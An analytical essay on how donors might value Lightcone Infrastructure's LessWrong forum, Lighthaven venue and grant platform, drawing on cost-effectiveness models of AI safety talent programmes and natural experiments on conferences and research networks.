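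A 25% improvement is a lot to claim. Many strong projects would have got money from the same funders under any sensible method, so the process could only have helped by moving the rest. If it moved a quarter of the money, the moved dollars had to do twice as much good as they would have done otherwise. If it moved a tenth, they had to do three and a half times as much. Habryka's best guess is that the process doubled the value of the grants, which would require, for example, moving half of the money to projects three times as good. Such gains are possible in a field where people disagree so much about which work matters, but the higher figures require the projects that would otherwise have been funded to be very poor.

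Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, describes the method as good enough that participants can answer honestly and get reasonable results (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). He also describes the 2026 round as badly overstretched. Even after a first filter, evaluators had more than 200 applications, and the fund expected them to spend about 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more time than expected, sometimes several times more in past rounds, and still felt he didn't have enough. An algorithm that combines evaluators' opinions efficiently can't do much to improve opinions formed that quickly.

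Later funding could provide a rough test. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) applies this test to Manifund's own early grants. In 2023 its grantmakers gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that its stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on the whole programme.

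Someone could do the same for the S-Process by comparing projects that just got funding with projects that just missed it. Later funding would show that other grantmakers liked a project, but not necessarily that the project did good. One huge grant can also determine the result of the comparison, and the original grant may have helped the project attract more money. Even a flawed comparison would be better than none, though, and the fund has published its recommendations for more than six years.

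### What funders pay at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons opened in July 2026 to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. On top of each grant, funders pay 3% to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they followed, though large funders pay less. Rounds are planned for every three months, and evaluators no longer have to review every application, which should relieve some of the strain that Mowshowitz described.

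The fee is the first price put on the method. A funder who pays 5% must expect the platform to make their grants at least 5% more valuable, or to save them an equivalent amount of trouble. If the improvement is actually 20% to 30%, a $20 million round produces $4 million to $6 million of extra value for $1 million in fees, leaving the funders a surplus of $3 million to $5 million. Lighthaven's rule of splitting the gain equally would allow a total fee of 10% to 15%, if the platform cost little to run.

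So far the fee is consistent with Habryka's claim but does little to support it, because the fee covers more than an algorithm. Lightcone also carries out the final checks, writes the contracts and sends the payments. Charities commonly pay 6% to 12% of their income to a fiscal sponsor, an established nonprofit that receives and manages donations for them. Lightcone does this for several small projects, mostly for free. Those projects received about $1 million in 2025, and Lightcone values the service at $40,000 to $120,000. Compared with those rates, 3% looks cheap for the paperwork alone.

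When the platform opened, Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Tentative pledges came to about $24 million. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million, and two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. The Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is now part of Lightcone, were to add about $4 million. Expectations later rose to roughly $45 million, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the round's grants were decided.

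| Grants per round | Platform fee (3%) | Platform fees over four rounds | Evaluators' fee per round (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $450,000 | $1.8 million | $300,000 |
| $20 million | $600,000 | $2.4 million | $400,000 |
| $25 million | $750,000 | $3.0 million | $500,000 |
| $45 million | $1.35 million | $5.4 million | $900,000 |

At $20 million a quarter, the platform would earn $2.4 million a year, more than the $2 million or so that Lightcone sought from donors for 2026. Three people to run it, at Lightcone's usual $233,000 each, would cost about $700,000 and leave $1.7 million.

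Discounts would reduce this income. Tallinn and Moskovitz accounted for more than 60% of the original pledges, and if they paid half the normal platform fee, fee income on about $24 million would drop from roughly $730,000 to $500,000. The first round may also be unusually large. Funders can leave at any time, and Moskovitz's plan to give $10 million over the first year depends on the first round going well.

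Others have begun to build on the platform. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* shows that the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, now takes applications there. If this continues, Lightcone may need much less from donors in 2027 than it did in 2026, so donors asked to cover its budget have reason to find out first how much the fees have brought in.

A percentage fee gives Lightcone and its evaluators a reason to care more about the size of a round than its quality. In a $20 million round with fifteen evaluators, each earns about $27,000 on average, and those whom funders trust most will earn far more. Funders can read the evaluators' reasoning before they commit money, which helps, but they will find it harder to judge whether the grants were good. By the time they can, they will have paid the fees for many more rounds.

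## Convert the benefit into years of research

A donor choosing between a forum and a research group wants to know how much research each would add. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published models for comparing courses, prizes and conference events with a researcher's salary on a single scale. Several of the programmes were the Center's own, and none was a forum or a permanent venue.

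The unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability and at the peak of their career. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. A year of research that differs from this standard counts as more or less than one QARY.

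### Inside the model

For each participant, the model adds up 60 years of possible research:

QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (time × relevance × productivity × chance of staying × discount) dt

| Term | Meaning | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Value of an hour of this person's work, compared with a scientist's | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Research ability, compared with the average in machine learning | About 0.9 to 1.5 in the programmes |
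| Time | Share of a full working year spent on research | 1 for full-time work |
| Relevance | Value of the topic, compared with adversarial robustness | From 0 to 100 |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
| Chance of staying | Probability of still working in AI | Falls over a career |
| Discount | Value of later research compared with research now | Falls 20% a year |

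For students, the role term also includes the chance of getting a research job. The modellers calculate the total with and without the programme, multiply the difference by the number of participants, and divide by the cost in millions of dollars.

Suppose a $200,000 course enrolls ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Because of the course, those who succeed work on adversarial robustness instead of topics irrelevant to safety, from two years after the course until year 60. The course adds 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million.

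This example leaves out the discount. At 20% a year, those 58 years of work are worth only 2.9 years of work today, so the course produces about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million. The Center discounts so steeply because young research topics tend to grow exponentially, so a topic that had started a year earlier might have 20% more researchers now. The Center accepts that others disagree, because the most useful safety research may need more advanced AI systems to study. Someone who holds that view could value later research more than research today, while at the Center's rate it would take six years of research eight years from now to equal one year today.

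### The 2023 results

The Center compared the programmes with two hypothetical grants. One pays a research scientist for a year, and the other pays a PhD student for five. Both researchers would work on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in an AI model. Without the grants, neither would do anything relevant to safety.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
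| Social event on safety at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| *Hire a scientist for one year* | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| *Fund a PhD student for five years* | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
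| Summer course in machine-learning safety | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship (for high-school students) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The Center had already discontinued the summer course by 2023, the student group was a composite of several real ones, and the modellers hadn't discussed their assumptions with the key organisers of Atlas. Atlas also had aims other than technical research, which the model doesn't include. Atlas's score is low in large part because of the discount, since its participants were years away from doing research. Before the adjustments for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI, Atlas scored 340 per $1 million.

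These are average returns, and marginal returns can be much lower. The Center also modelled a workshop with $75,000 less in prizes and estimated that it would produce 250 QARYs instead of 360. The last $75,000 therefore adds 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average. The social has even less room to grow than the workshop.

The choice of topic affects the score more than the budget does. The Center considered a hypothetical prize like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but for research on AI systems that avoid seeking power, a topic it judged ten times as relevant. With slightly less prize money, this prize scored 9,900 per $1 million, compared with 390 for the Trojan Detection Challenge. A donor who disagrees with the Center about which topics matter could reverse almost any ranking in the table.

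The Center's models implicitly assign no value to policy work, such as that of politicians or lobbyists. If LessWrong helps a government adviser understand AI, that help counts for zero QARYs.

### Half a research year from a party

The NeurIPS social cost only about $15 per person, and professors made up a large part of the crowd. Its score also depends on how the event affected the people who came. The Center counted anyone who stayed longer than five minutes. In the model, the average relevance of their research rose from about 0.21 to 0.26 after the event, a gain of roughly half a QARY each. One commenter who worked through the code was surprised that a social could have such a large effect and asked whether the Center knew of an especially valuable collaboration that had begun there.

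Another reader asked where such numbers came from. The modellers said they had asked people with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then weighted those topics by the Center's own views of their relevance. They agreed that this was "far from a perfect process" and said they would prefer to survey participants. They also argued that the assumed effects mattered little for ranking the three professional programmes, because those effects differed only by a factor of about two, while costs per participant differed by a factor of 20. The reader accepted this as a way to turn intuitions into decisions, but didn't see how it would help anyone who lacked those intuitions.

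The reply also doesn't justify the comparison with hiring a scientist. The social's score per dollar is about 170 times as high, so the two would tie if the average relevance of attendees' research had risen by 0.0003 instead of 0.05. A survey of 300 people couldn't distinguish between those two increases.

Readers of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* were more puzzled by the hypothetical grants, and asked how one year of a scientist's work could be worth 84 years. The modellers confirmed that they had counted trojans research ten times as much as adversarial robustness and had also assumed the scientist was ten times as able as average. Multiplying these gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84. For the PhD student, they gave a rough calculation of 100 × 0.5 (productivity) × 0.1 (role) × 5 years × 0.5 (discounting), or about 12.5, which more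 exact inputs bring down to nearly the published 8.7. Another commenter searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to one.

Whether field-building beats hiring depends on that setting. A scientist of average ability would produce only 17 QARYs per $1 million, slightly fewer than the discontinued summer course. If the tenfold scientist cost $200,000 instead of $500,000, hiring would produce 420, more than everything except the two conference events. Either case is plausible, depending on how good the donor is at finding exceptional people.

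### What an added researcher has cost since

Later evaluations mostly use a simpler measure, the cost of adding one person to the field. In January 2024, Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* assessed a programme that puts newcomers into small research teams. Arb traced 101 past participants and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety since the camp but not before. It then excluded those with earlier research experience in related fields, which left eight who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

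Arb estimated that the camp converted 5% to 10% of participants into researchers. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000, most likely $12,000 to $30,000. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb's directors had attended the camp. Arb's most cautious conversion rate is 1.6%, which assumes that the camp converted only the four people who called it pivotal in Arb's survey, and nobody who didn't respond. At that rate, each new researcher would cost roughly $38,000 to $190,000.

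A commenter on Arb Research's assessment converted the result into about 75 QARYs per $1 million, or half that if new researchers take three years to get started. The 75 is consistent with a cost of $30,000 per researcher, ten years of work each, and half of them becoming scientists. QARY figures are comparable only if the same person chose the weights, so the 75 can't be compared directly with the Center's 170 for hiring a scientist. The 170 includes a hundredfold bonus for ability and topic that the 75 does not. Without that bonus, hiring scores 1.7.

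More recent figures from the large training programmes are harder to use. MATS puts the cost of an extra fellow in 2026 at $40,800 and reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work on AI safety, which implies $51,000 per alumnus in the field. The $40,800 may be too low, because MATS now offers fellows $5,000 a month plus $8,000 a month for computing, or $39,000 over three months before housing and staff. The $51,000 is also the cost of adding someone to the field only if none of these alumni would have joined it without MATS. Ryan Kidd says the programme's main aim is to get talented people into the field faster. If a fellow would have arrived anyway six months later, the $40,800 buys half a year of research, which is about $82,000 per year before salary.

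MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its alumni. It warns in its analysis that the most successful alumni are the most likely to answer, so the results are evidence of an upper limit on what MATS achieved.

ARENA, a five-week London course in the technical skills for safety research, finished its eighth round in June 2026 with 26 participants. Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Participants thought they would have needed 9.6 weeks to learn the material on their own. If so, the course saved 26 people 4.6 weeks each, or about 2.4 years of work in total. This may understate the benefit, since one participant said the course mattered mainly for the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

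BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million and taught more than 10,000 people, and it advertises on its website that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". Dividing $71 million by 2,500 roles gives about $28,000 per role, but this figure means very little because BlueDot hasn't spent all the money, has given out $12.6 million as grants, and doesn't let outsiders see which roles it counts as impactful.

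In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audits 17 programmes and criticises that BlueDot statistic. Only one programme had published a cost per outcome that included all its overheads, and none had compared its participants with similar people who didn't take part. ML4Good, which wasn't in the audit, responded by publishing its own assessment, including its full cost per outcome. For now, donors have better cost data for LessWrong than for most programmes that train researchers.

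### Applying the model to a forum

A forum has no list of participants to trace. In the Center's models, programmes also have an effect mainly by moving people into relevant research, but many of LessWrong's most valuable readers already do that research. If the site helps them, it changes the productivity term, which the Center used only to represent the normal rise and fall of productivity over a career. The effect on each person is likely to be small.

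Suppose LessWrong costs $1 million a year and 1,000 safety researchers use it. (BlueDot estimates that only a few thousand people work to make AI go well.) If the site makes each researcher 0.5% more productive, which is ten hours in a 2,000-hour year, it adds 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 research years. Suppose it also brings in three new researchers a year, who each start three years later and work for ten years. With the Center's discount, each is worth about two years of present work, so together they add about six more research years.

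All of these inputs are invented, and the unit here is simply a year of ordinary AI safety research, with no bonus for topic or ability. The total is about 11 research years. If a year of research costs $200,000, the same $1 million would pay for five. Changing one input at a time gives these totals:

| Input | Starting guess | Range | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who use the site | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 9 to 16 |
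| Change in their productivity | +0.5% | −1% to +3% | −4 to 36 |
| New researchers per year | 3 | 0 to 10 | 5 to 25 |
| Yearly discount | 20% | 30% to 10% | 8 to 19 |

The result depends most on the change in productivity. At the low end of its range, each researcher loses 20 hours a year to the forum, about five minutes per working day, and the forum does net harm even counting the people it recruits. At the high end, the forum is worth seven times as much as hiring. Nobody has measured the change in productivity, and the survey evidence on what brought people into the field mostly concerns new researchers rather than productivity.

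Very different forums can also produce the same average gain of 0.5%. If 1,000 people each gain ten hours, the total is the same as if five people double their output and the other 995 gain nothing. Habryka expects LessWrong's benefits to be closer to the second pattern, so an evaluator should look for the few people who gained the most.

The comparison also depends on how much researchers differ in ability, which is disputed. A donor who can hire the Center's tenfold scientist for $500,000 can hire two for $1 million. That buys about 17 ordinary research years after discounting, so the donor should choose them over this forum. The forum's 11 years are also an average for the whole site, and the return on the next $100,000 could differ.

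### Sempere's count of LessWrong's research

Two years before the Center's models, the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere tried a different method. Sempere's *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), which covers groups that try to improve the long-term future, estimates LessWrong's output directly from its posts. It counts every 100 votes as two weeks of a researcher's time. Posts received about 40,000 votes in 2020, which makes 800 weeks, or about 17 researcher-years. The site had around six staff, so it seemed to produce nearly three years of research for each year of staff time.

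Votes are a weak measure of research. A popular post about productivity habits earns as many votes as a technical result, and if the number of readers doubles, the votes may double without anyone doing more work. Sempere called the exchange rate a rough approximation and used the figures mainly to check his own impressions. He also asked whether people would have written the same posts elsewhere. If 65% of the posts would have appeared anyway, the remaining output is six researcher-years, the same as the staff time spent on the site.

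Other evidence suggests that LessWrong did more than republish existing work. Of the 14 users who had joined since the start of 2019 and earned more than 500 karma (the site's points for well-received writing), only about three belonged to organisations in the effective altruism movement. Sempere estimated that the site was gaining around ten very active users a year and thought their combined output probably matched that of a small or medium-sized research institute. But staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group that already paid them to do research, had written around a quarter of the most highly voted posts in the site's review of 2018.

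Sempere had hoped to produce estimates like those of GiveWell, which estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar, but with far more uncertainty. He stopped before giving final numbers because he would have had to settle the open questions about each organisation and then convert the answers to a common unit. He considered using a "quality-adjusted research project" as the unit, but doubted that projects in different fields were worth the same. He had also found that estimating the measurable part of an organisation's impact and scaling it up to the whole led to large errors. The forum calculation above is open to the same criticism if a donor uses it to value everything LessWrong does.

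### Another attempt in 2025

Lydia Nottingham (2025), in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, spent about 20 hours on a project for Manifund to estimate the cost-effectiveness of extra donations to AI safety nonprofits. Because there were more than 50 nonprofits, Nottingham first sorted them by how they hoped to help. Some build checks that AI models must pass before release, some develop methods for making models safe, and some support the other two groups.

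Nottingham then concentrated on groups working to make very advanced systems safe, partly because outsiders find their work hardest to judge. Six of the 13 on the list were openly asking for donations. Nottingham read what those six had published, was "pretty unsure how to rank" them, and gave no estimates. Nottingham did not assess the supporting organisations, which would include infrastructure, beyond the initial sorting.

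A small donor who sees that a large funder hasn't funded a project can't tell whether the funder rejected it or never received an application. Nottingham asked Open Philanthropy and Longview, which advises wealthy donors, to explain more of their decisions, and suggested that Manifund let experts comment on projects anonymously.

### Is a rough estimate better than none?

Michaël Trazzi asked for public cost-effectiveness estimates in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025). Dickens answered that anyone making one would have to invent the most important inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that different choices would completely change the result. He still thought people should make more such estimates. Neel Nanda suggested first stating a set of beliefs about AI, then estimating what another $1 million would do if those beliefs were true. This would suit disputes such as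 the one over relevance, where two donors can disagree by a factor of 100 without either miscalculating.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy after working at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates in this field go out of date quickly. A line of research can come and go within a few years, while one study that GiveWell relies on took about eight. Zabel also thought there were too few small and medium-sized donors to make the effort worthwhile. Both objections are weaker for infrastructure, because LessWrong has done much the same job since its 2017 relaunch and Lightcone depends on the sort of donors who would read an evaluation.

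The same argument took place two years earlier in the replies to *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, a question from the forum user Eevee (2023). One reply warned that a final number could mislead donors who don't know how uncertain it is. Thomas Larsen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave two examples to show that rough numbers can still help. He supposed that 3,000 years of research had solved 1% of the problem of aligning AI, and that solving all of it would be half of what humanity needs to survive. An average year of research would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about 1.7 in a million. A campaign with a 4% chance of passing a law that cuts the risk by one percentage point would lower the chance of catastrophe by 400 in a million.

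Larsen called both estimates "terrible" and said a badly designed law could increase the risk instead. But unlike the QARY, the estimates put policy and research on one scale. By these estimates, the campaign is worth about 240 years of average research, or $48 million at $200,000 a year. A donor who thinks that absurd has to say whether Larsen overestimated the law's chance of passing, overestimated how much it would help, or underestimated what research has achieved.

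The shortage of evaluations has practical causes too. An analyst known as Larks reviewed AI safety organisations every year until 2021, and told Eevee that the work had become huge and somewhat painful, and that it was unclear how many people it helped. Austin Chen of Manifund told Trazzi that few people have the skill for this work, and that publishing criticism in such a close-knit field takes a thick skin. By April 2026 Manifund had published one cost-effectiveness analysis, of YouTube channels about AI safety, and had no others in preparation.

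Some of the missing work already exists. Kidd told Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving had done several very detailed investigations of MATS but never released them. He doubted that an independent evaluator could do better, since few people understand AI safety well enough and the big funders employ most of them. If he is right, publishing those investigations would help other donors more than commissioning a new model, and would cost the funder very little.

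## Estimate what would have happened otherwise

The hypothetical forum added about 11 years of research per $1 million, while hiring added five. The forum loses this advantage if its users would have got about 55% of the benefit elsewhere.

A donor with $10,000 needs to know what would change if the money went to another organisation. People who argue about the value of community infrastructure often have different comparisons in mind. Someone defending LessWrong's record may imagine that nobody relaunched the site in 2017, while a critic may imagine it closing next month.

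| Comparison | What it helps to decide | Rough answer for Lightcone |
|---|---|---|
| The service never existed | How much credit its builders and past donors deserve | Probably a large loss, especially in the field's early years |
| The service closes now | Whether it is worth its yearly cost | A smaller loss, because the old posts survive and people have other places to go |
| One donor gives elsewhere | Whether to donate | Usually a small change, but a large one if Lightcone is near its shutdown threshold |

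The field in 2017 gives some idea of a world without the forum. Researchers could already write blogs, submit papers and talk privately, yet the subject was very hard to learn from public writing. In 2020 Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that the AI Alignment Forum had improved the teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10", according to Lightcone Infrastructure. The field was growing over the same years, so some of the improvement would have come anyway. Habryka accepts that it is hard to establish what would have happened otherwise. He counts 30,000 "additional" posts since the relaunch, meaning only that people added that many to the site.

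A donation today can't change that history. If LessWrong closed now, its existing posts would stay online somewhere, but readers would lose the moderation and new discussion. Someone could copy the site, since its code is public, but getting writers and readers to move together would be harder. Lighthaven's clients would book hotels. Lightcone's staff would find other jobs, and any AI safety work they did there would make up for part of the loss.

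The impact of an individual donor's gift depends on how much would be lost if LessWrong closed and on the chance that the gift prevents closure. A $10,000 gift is 0.5% of a $2 million budget, but the donor can't claim 0.5% of everything LessWrong has ever achieved, because most of those achievements don't depend on the gift.

### What people would use instead

For writers who already have a following, personal blogs and newsletters on services such as Substack are good substitutes. Paul Christiano had his own blog about alignment when he wrote *What Failure Looks Like*, one of his most influential essays, yet he published it only on the Alignment Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure offers this as evidence of the forum's influence. It shows that Christiano preferred the forum, but he could have published the essay on his blog instead. Alex Zhu, whose questions and answers explained Christiano's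 research programme, was much less well known and would have had few readers on a new blog.

Academic venues already publish some of the same work. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and others, came out as both a paper and a series of posts. Journals are slow, as Daniel Kokotajlo found with his philosophy paper, but they do provide some criticism before publication. Habryka says that alignment researchers have very little incentive to review each other's work closely or try to replicate it, and he would like Lightcone to build a system for this. So a researcher with a finished experiment may lose little by sending it to a conference instead of LessWrong, though someone with a half-formed argument about AI strategy would lose more.

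Private chat groups suit their members but do little for newcomers who don't know the leading researchers. Habryka thinks Zhu might have spent just as long working out Christiano's views without a forum. But Eliezer Yudkowsky wouldn't have read the result, and other researchers wouldn't have seen Yudkowsky's reply.

The obvious substitutes for Lighthaven are hotels and conference centres. A donor should not subtract the value of these alternatives from the surplus calculated from organisers' willingness to pay, because that surplus is already the gain over a hotel.

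That calculation works less well for events that exist because of the venue. Austin Chen got the idea for Manifest, a festival about prediction markets, while walking around Lighthaven during a meetup, and Lightcone's staff taught his inexperienced team how to run it. Without Lighthaven, there might have been no festival at all, rather than one at a hotel. The venue's popularity is weaker evidence of what it adds to established events. Attendees at conferences that asked gave it an average of 9.4 out of 10, but nobody has published their ratings of the same conferences held elsewhere. MATS's summer programme left, which shows that at least one large client had a good alternative.

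The closest substitute for LessWrong is the same site run by one or two staff. The period from mid-2021 provides some evidence of how that would go, because Lightcone put much of its effort into in-person work, including a year spent renovating Lighthaven. Many measures of the site's activity still peaked in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* brought in readers. Users had also told the team in interviews that difficulty finding collaborators and getting good feedback held them back more than any problem a new website feature could fix.

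This makes it likely that a small team could keep the forum useful for a year or two. It is weaker evidence for the longer run, because the site declined badly through neglect before 2017 and moderators now face far more AI-written submissions than they did in 2023.

### Would the posts have appeared anyway?

Writers have limited time, so a post on LessWrong may replace something they would have published elsewhere. In that case, the site's totals overstate what it adds. The displacement could do harm if it keeps good arguments from readers who never visit LessWrong but would have found them in a journal or newspaper.

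Lightcone Infrastructure replies that no other site has discussion of the same quality. Habryka says LessWrong gives researchers a thoughtful audience, which leads them to write things they otherwise wouldn't. He points out that most of the good alignment research on the site appears nowhere else, and concludes that the vast majority would not have been published without the forum.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Authors who are happy with LessWrong have little reason to publish the same thing twice, so we would see few duplicates whether or not they had other options. Even if LessWrong is the best place for this kind of discussion, its impact depends on how much better it is than the second best.

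Testimony from writers is more useful. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in 2021 that LessWrong had made him feel better about polishing and posting previously private material, including a series of dialogues about computer security. Without LessWrong, those dialogues might well have stayed private. But Bensinger also mentioned a dialogue that had already appeared on another website, Arbital, so LessWrong only gave that one more readers.

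Lightcone has sometimes prompted the writing itself. Gwern wrote *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a widely read story about an AI takeover, at a retreat Lightcone hosted, after other people there said they found a sudden takeover hard to picture. He hosts the story on his own popular website, so he didn't need LessWrong to publish it, but he might not have written it without the retreat.

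Displacement is probably common among established authors with finished work, and probably rarer for newcomers, comments and informal notes, which have fewer other outlets. Someone could check this fairly easily by taking the 100 best-regarded alignment posts of the past two years and asking each author where the post would otherwise have appeared.

### If most of the activity moved

Suppose 70% of LessWrong's useful activity would move elsewhere if the site closed, and that activity would be worth 80% as much there. The substitutes would preserve 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the value, so closing the site would lose 44%. If the site costs $1 million a year, it has to produce about $2.3 million of benefit a year to be worth keeping open.

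Taking 44% of the invented forum's 11 research years leaves 4.8, slightly fewer than the five from hiring. (That reduction is right only if the 11 years compared the forum with having nothing at all. If the assumed gain in productivity was already the gain over blogs and chat groups, there is nothing more to take off.)

Other guesses give very different losses:

| Share of activity that moves | Worth 60% as much | Worth 80% as much | Worth 95% as much |
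|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% lost | 60% lost | 53% lost |
| 70% | 58% lost | 44% lost | 34% lost |
| 90% | 46% lost | 28% lost | 15% lost |

Across this table, the forum's contribution ranges from 1.6 to 7.7 research years per $1 million.

An average of 70% also hides which activity would move elsewhere. Suppose ten posts in every 100 produce 90% of the value. If all ten would have appeared elsewhere, along with 60 of the other 90, closing the site loses 23% of the value. If none of the ten would have appeared elsewhere, but 70 of the others would, closing it loses 94%. Seventy posts move in both cases, so a donor learns more by asking about the few best posts than by estimating an overall rate.

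Closing LessWrong might also save less than its whole budget. If a smaller forum replaced it and needed $300,000 a year from the same donors, they would save $700,000, and LessWrong would need to produce only $1.6 million of benefit to be worth keeping.

The loss may shrink as people settle into new places. If it halved every year, the losses would be 44% of a year's value, then 22%, then 11%, adding up to about 88% of one year's value. Donors would save $1 million every year, so LessWrong would have to produce more than $11 million of benefit a year to justify staying open for ten years. But such a quick recovery seems too optimistic, because public writing on alignment was still in a poor state in 2017, after years in which LessWrong had been in decline and anyone could have built a replacement.

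### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

These percentages are all guesses. Researchers in other sciences have made better estimates by studying accidents and experiments that changed one group's access to a conference, a network or a collection but not a similar group's.

In August 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans with less than 48 hours' notice because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. It had already published the programme, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (*Lost in the Storm*, 2018) could identify the people who would have met. They collected data on 17,467 academics listed in the programmes of this meeting or a similar one in the Midwest between 2009 and 2012, and searched for papers that participants later wrote together.

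Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in collaboration among people due to attend the cancelled meeting with the change among those at the Midwest meeting, which took place as usual that April. If all political scientists had started collaborating less in 2012, the decline would appear in both groups, and the comparison would remove it.

The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. A simpler comparison of averages suggests that 76 fewer pairs wrote together, out of about 4,200 people on the programme. The fall was clear for people at different institutions but uncertain for colleagues at the same one. Pairs from the cancelled meeting who did publish together did so in journals ranked about five places lower out of 149.

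But Campos and colleagues found no detectable fall in the total number of papers people published. On average, each person wrote about 0.024 fewer papers with other participants and 0.018 more with outsiders, though neither change is statistically significant. Papers with outsiders therefore seem to have replaced about three-quarters of the lost papers, or about 61% if people who went to both meetings are left out. The three-quarters estimate is close to the 70% in the LessWrong example, but it is much too uncertain to confirm it.

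The conference therefore had a clearer effect on whom people worked with than on how much they published. Their publication in better journals suggests that it helped them find better partners. Campos and colleagues found no benefit to co-authors who could have discussed an existing paper in person at the conference.

In *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, two of the three researchers, de Leon and McQuillin, used the same hurricane to study how presenting a paper affects its citations. In a sample of 29,142 articles, they found that presentation at the conference raised an article's chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Some of that attention may have come at the expense of other articles.

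### Ninety minutes in the same room

An experiment gives researchers more control than a natural event such as a hurricane. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017), Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with Harvard Medical School to redesign a competition for up to $800,000 in medical imaging grants. To apply, a team needed at least one member who had attended an information evening. The organisers held three evenings for a total of 402 participants, and randomly divided those at each evening among four rooms.

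Each room held 28 to 43 people for 90 minutes. Half stood beside posters of their research ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from every room.

Pairs in the same room had a 0.28% chance of later applying for a grant together, about 75% higher than the 0.16% chance for pairs in different rooms on the same evening. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, when about 11 would have at the different-room rate. The estimate is shaky because it rests on only eight extra pairs, and in the simplest analysis it is significant only at the 10% level.

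The booklet let everybody read about everybody else's ideas, but people still formed more partnerships with those they had met. If that is generally true, a forum like LessWrong can't fully replace a venue like Lighthaven, however good the forum's search tools are. The benefit of meeting was greatest for people in the same clinical area, who made up 11 of the 19 same-room pairs but nine of the 33 pairs from different rooms.

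Boudreau and colleagues counted joint applications but not discoveries, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the new teams did better research than the teams their members would otherwise have joined.

### An early network

Bitnet let American academics send email and files between universities. It connected three universities in 1981, when it began, and 225 in 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006; final version 2008) uses this gradual spread to measure how Bitnet affected electrical engineers. The study covers 270 universities and papers in seven leading journals.

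Once both universities in a pair had joined Bitnet, their researchers were about 40% more likely to write a paper together in a given year. The rate didn't rise in the years before they joined, or when only one of the two had Bitnet. Both checks make it less likely that the increase came from ambitious universities adopting the network and collaborating more at the same time.

Middle-ranked universities gained most, mainly by working with top-ranked ones. Collaboration between middle-ranked and top-ranked universities rose by 133%. The increase was greatest when the two were close together, so email seems to have helped most when people could also meet.

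Agrawal and Goldfarb couldn't tell whether engineers became more productive overall, because they studied a fixed set of journals that published a fairly steady number of papers. A middle-ranked university that published more took space from someone else. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, a newer study by Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, partly answers this displacement objection by looking at patents, which don't compete for a fixed number of pages. It found that inventors connected to universities patented substantially more after those universities joined Bitnet.

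### A library of cells

The evidence that most closely matches a donor's choice concerns biological resource centres. These centres store cells and other living materials, check that they are labelled correctly, and send them to any scientist who needs them. Checking matters because scientists spent years using cell lines that a faster-growing line had contaminated.

In *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2010), Furman and Stern compared citations to 108 articles whose materials moved into the largest American centre with citations to 108 similar articles from the same journals. The materials moved because two research institutes ran short of money and one scientist changed jobs, so the moves did not depend on how promising the materials were.

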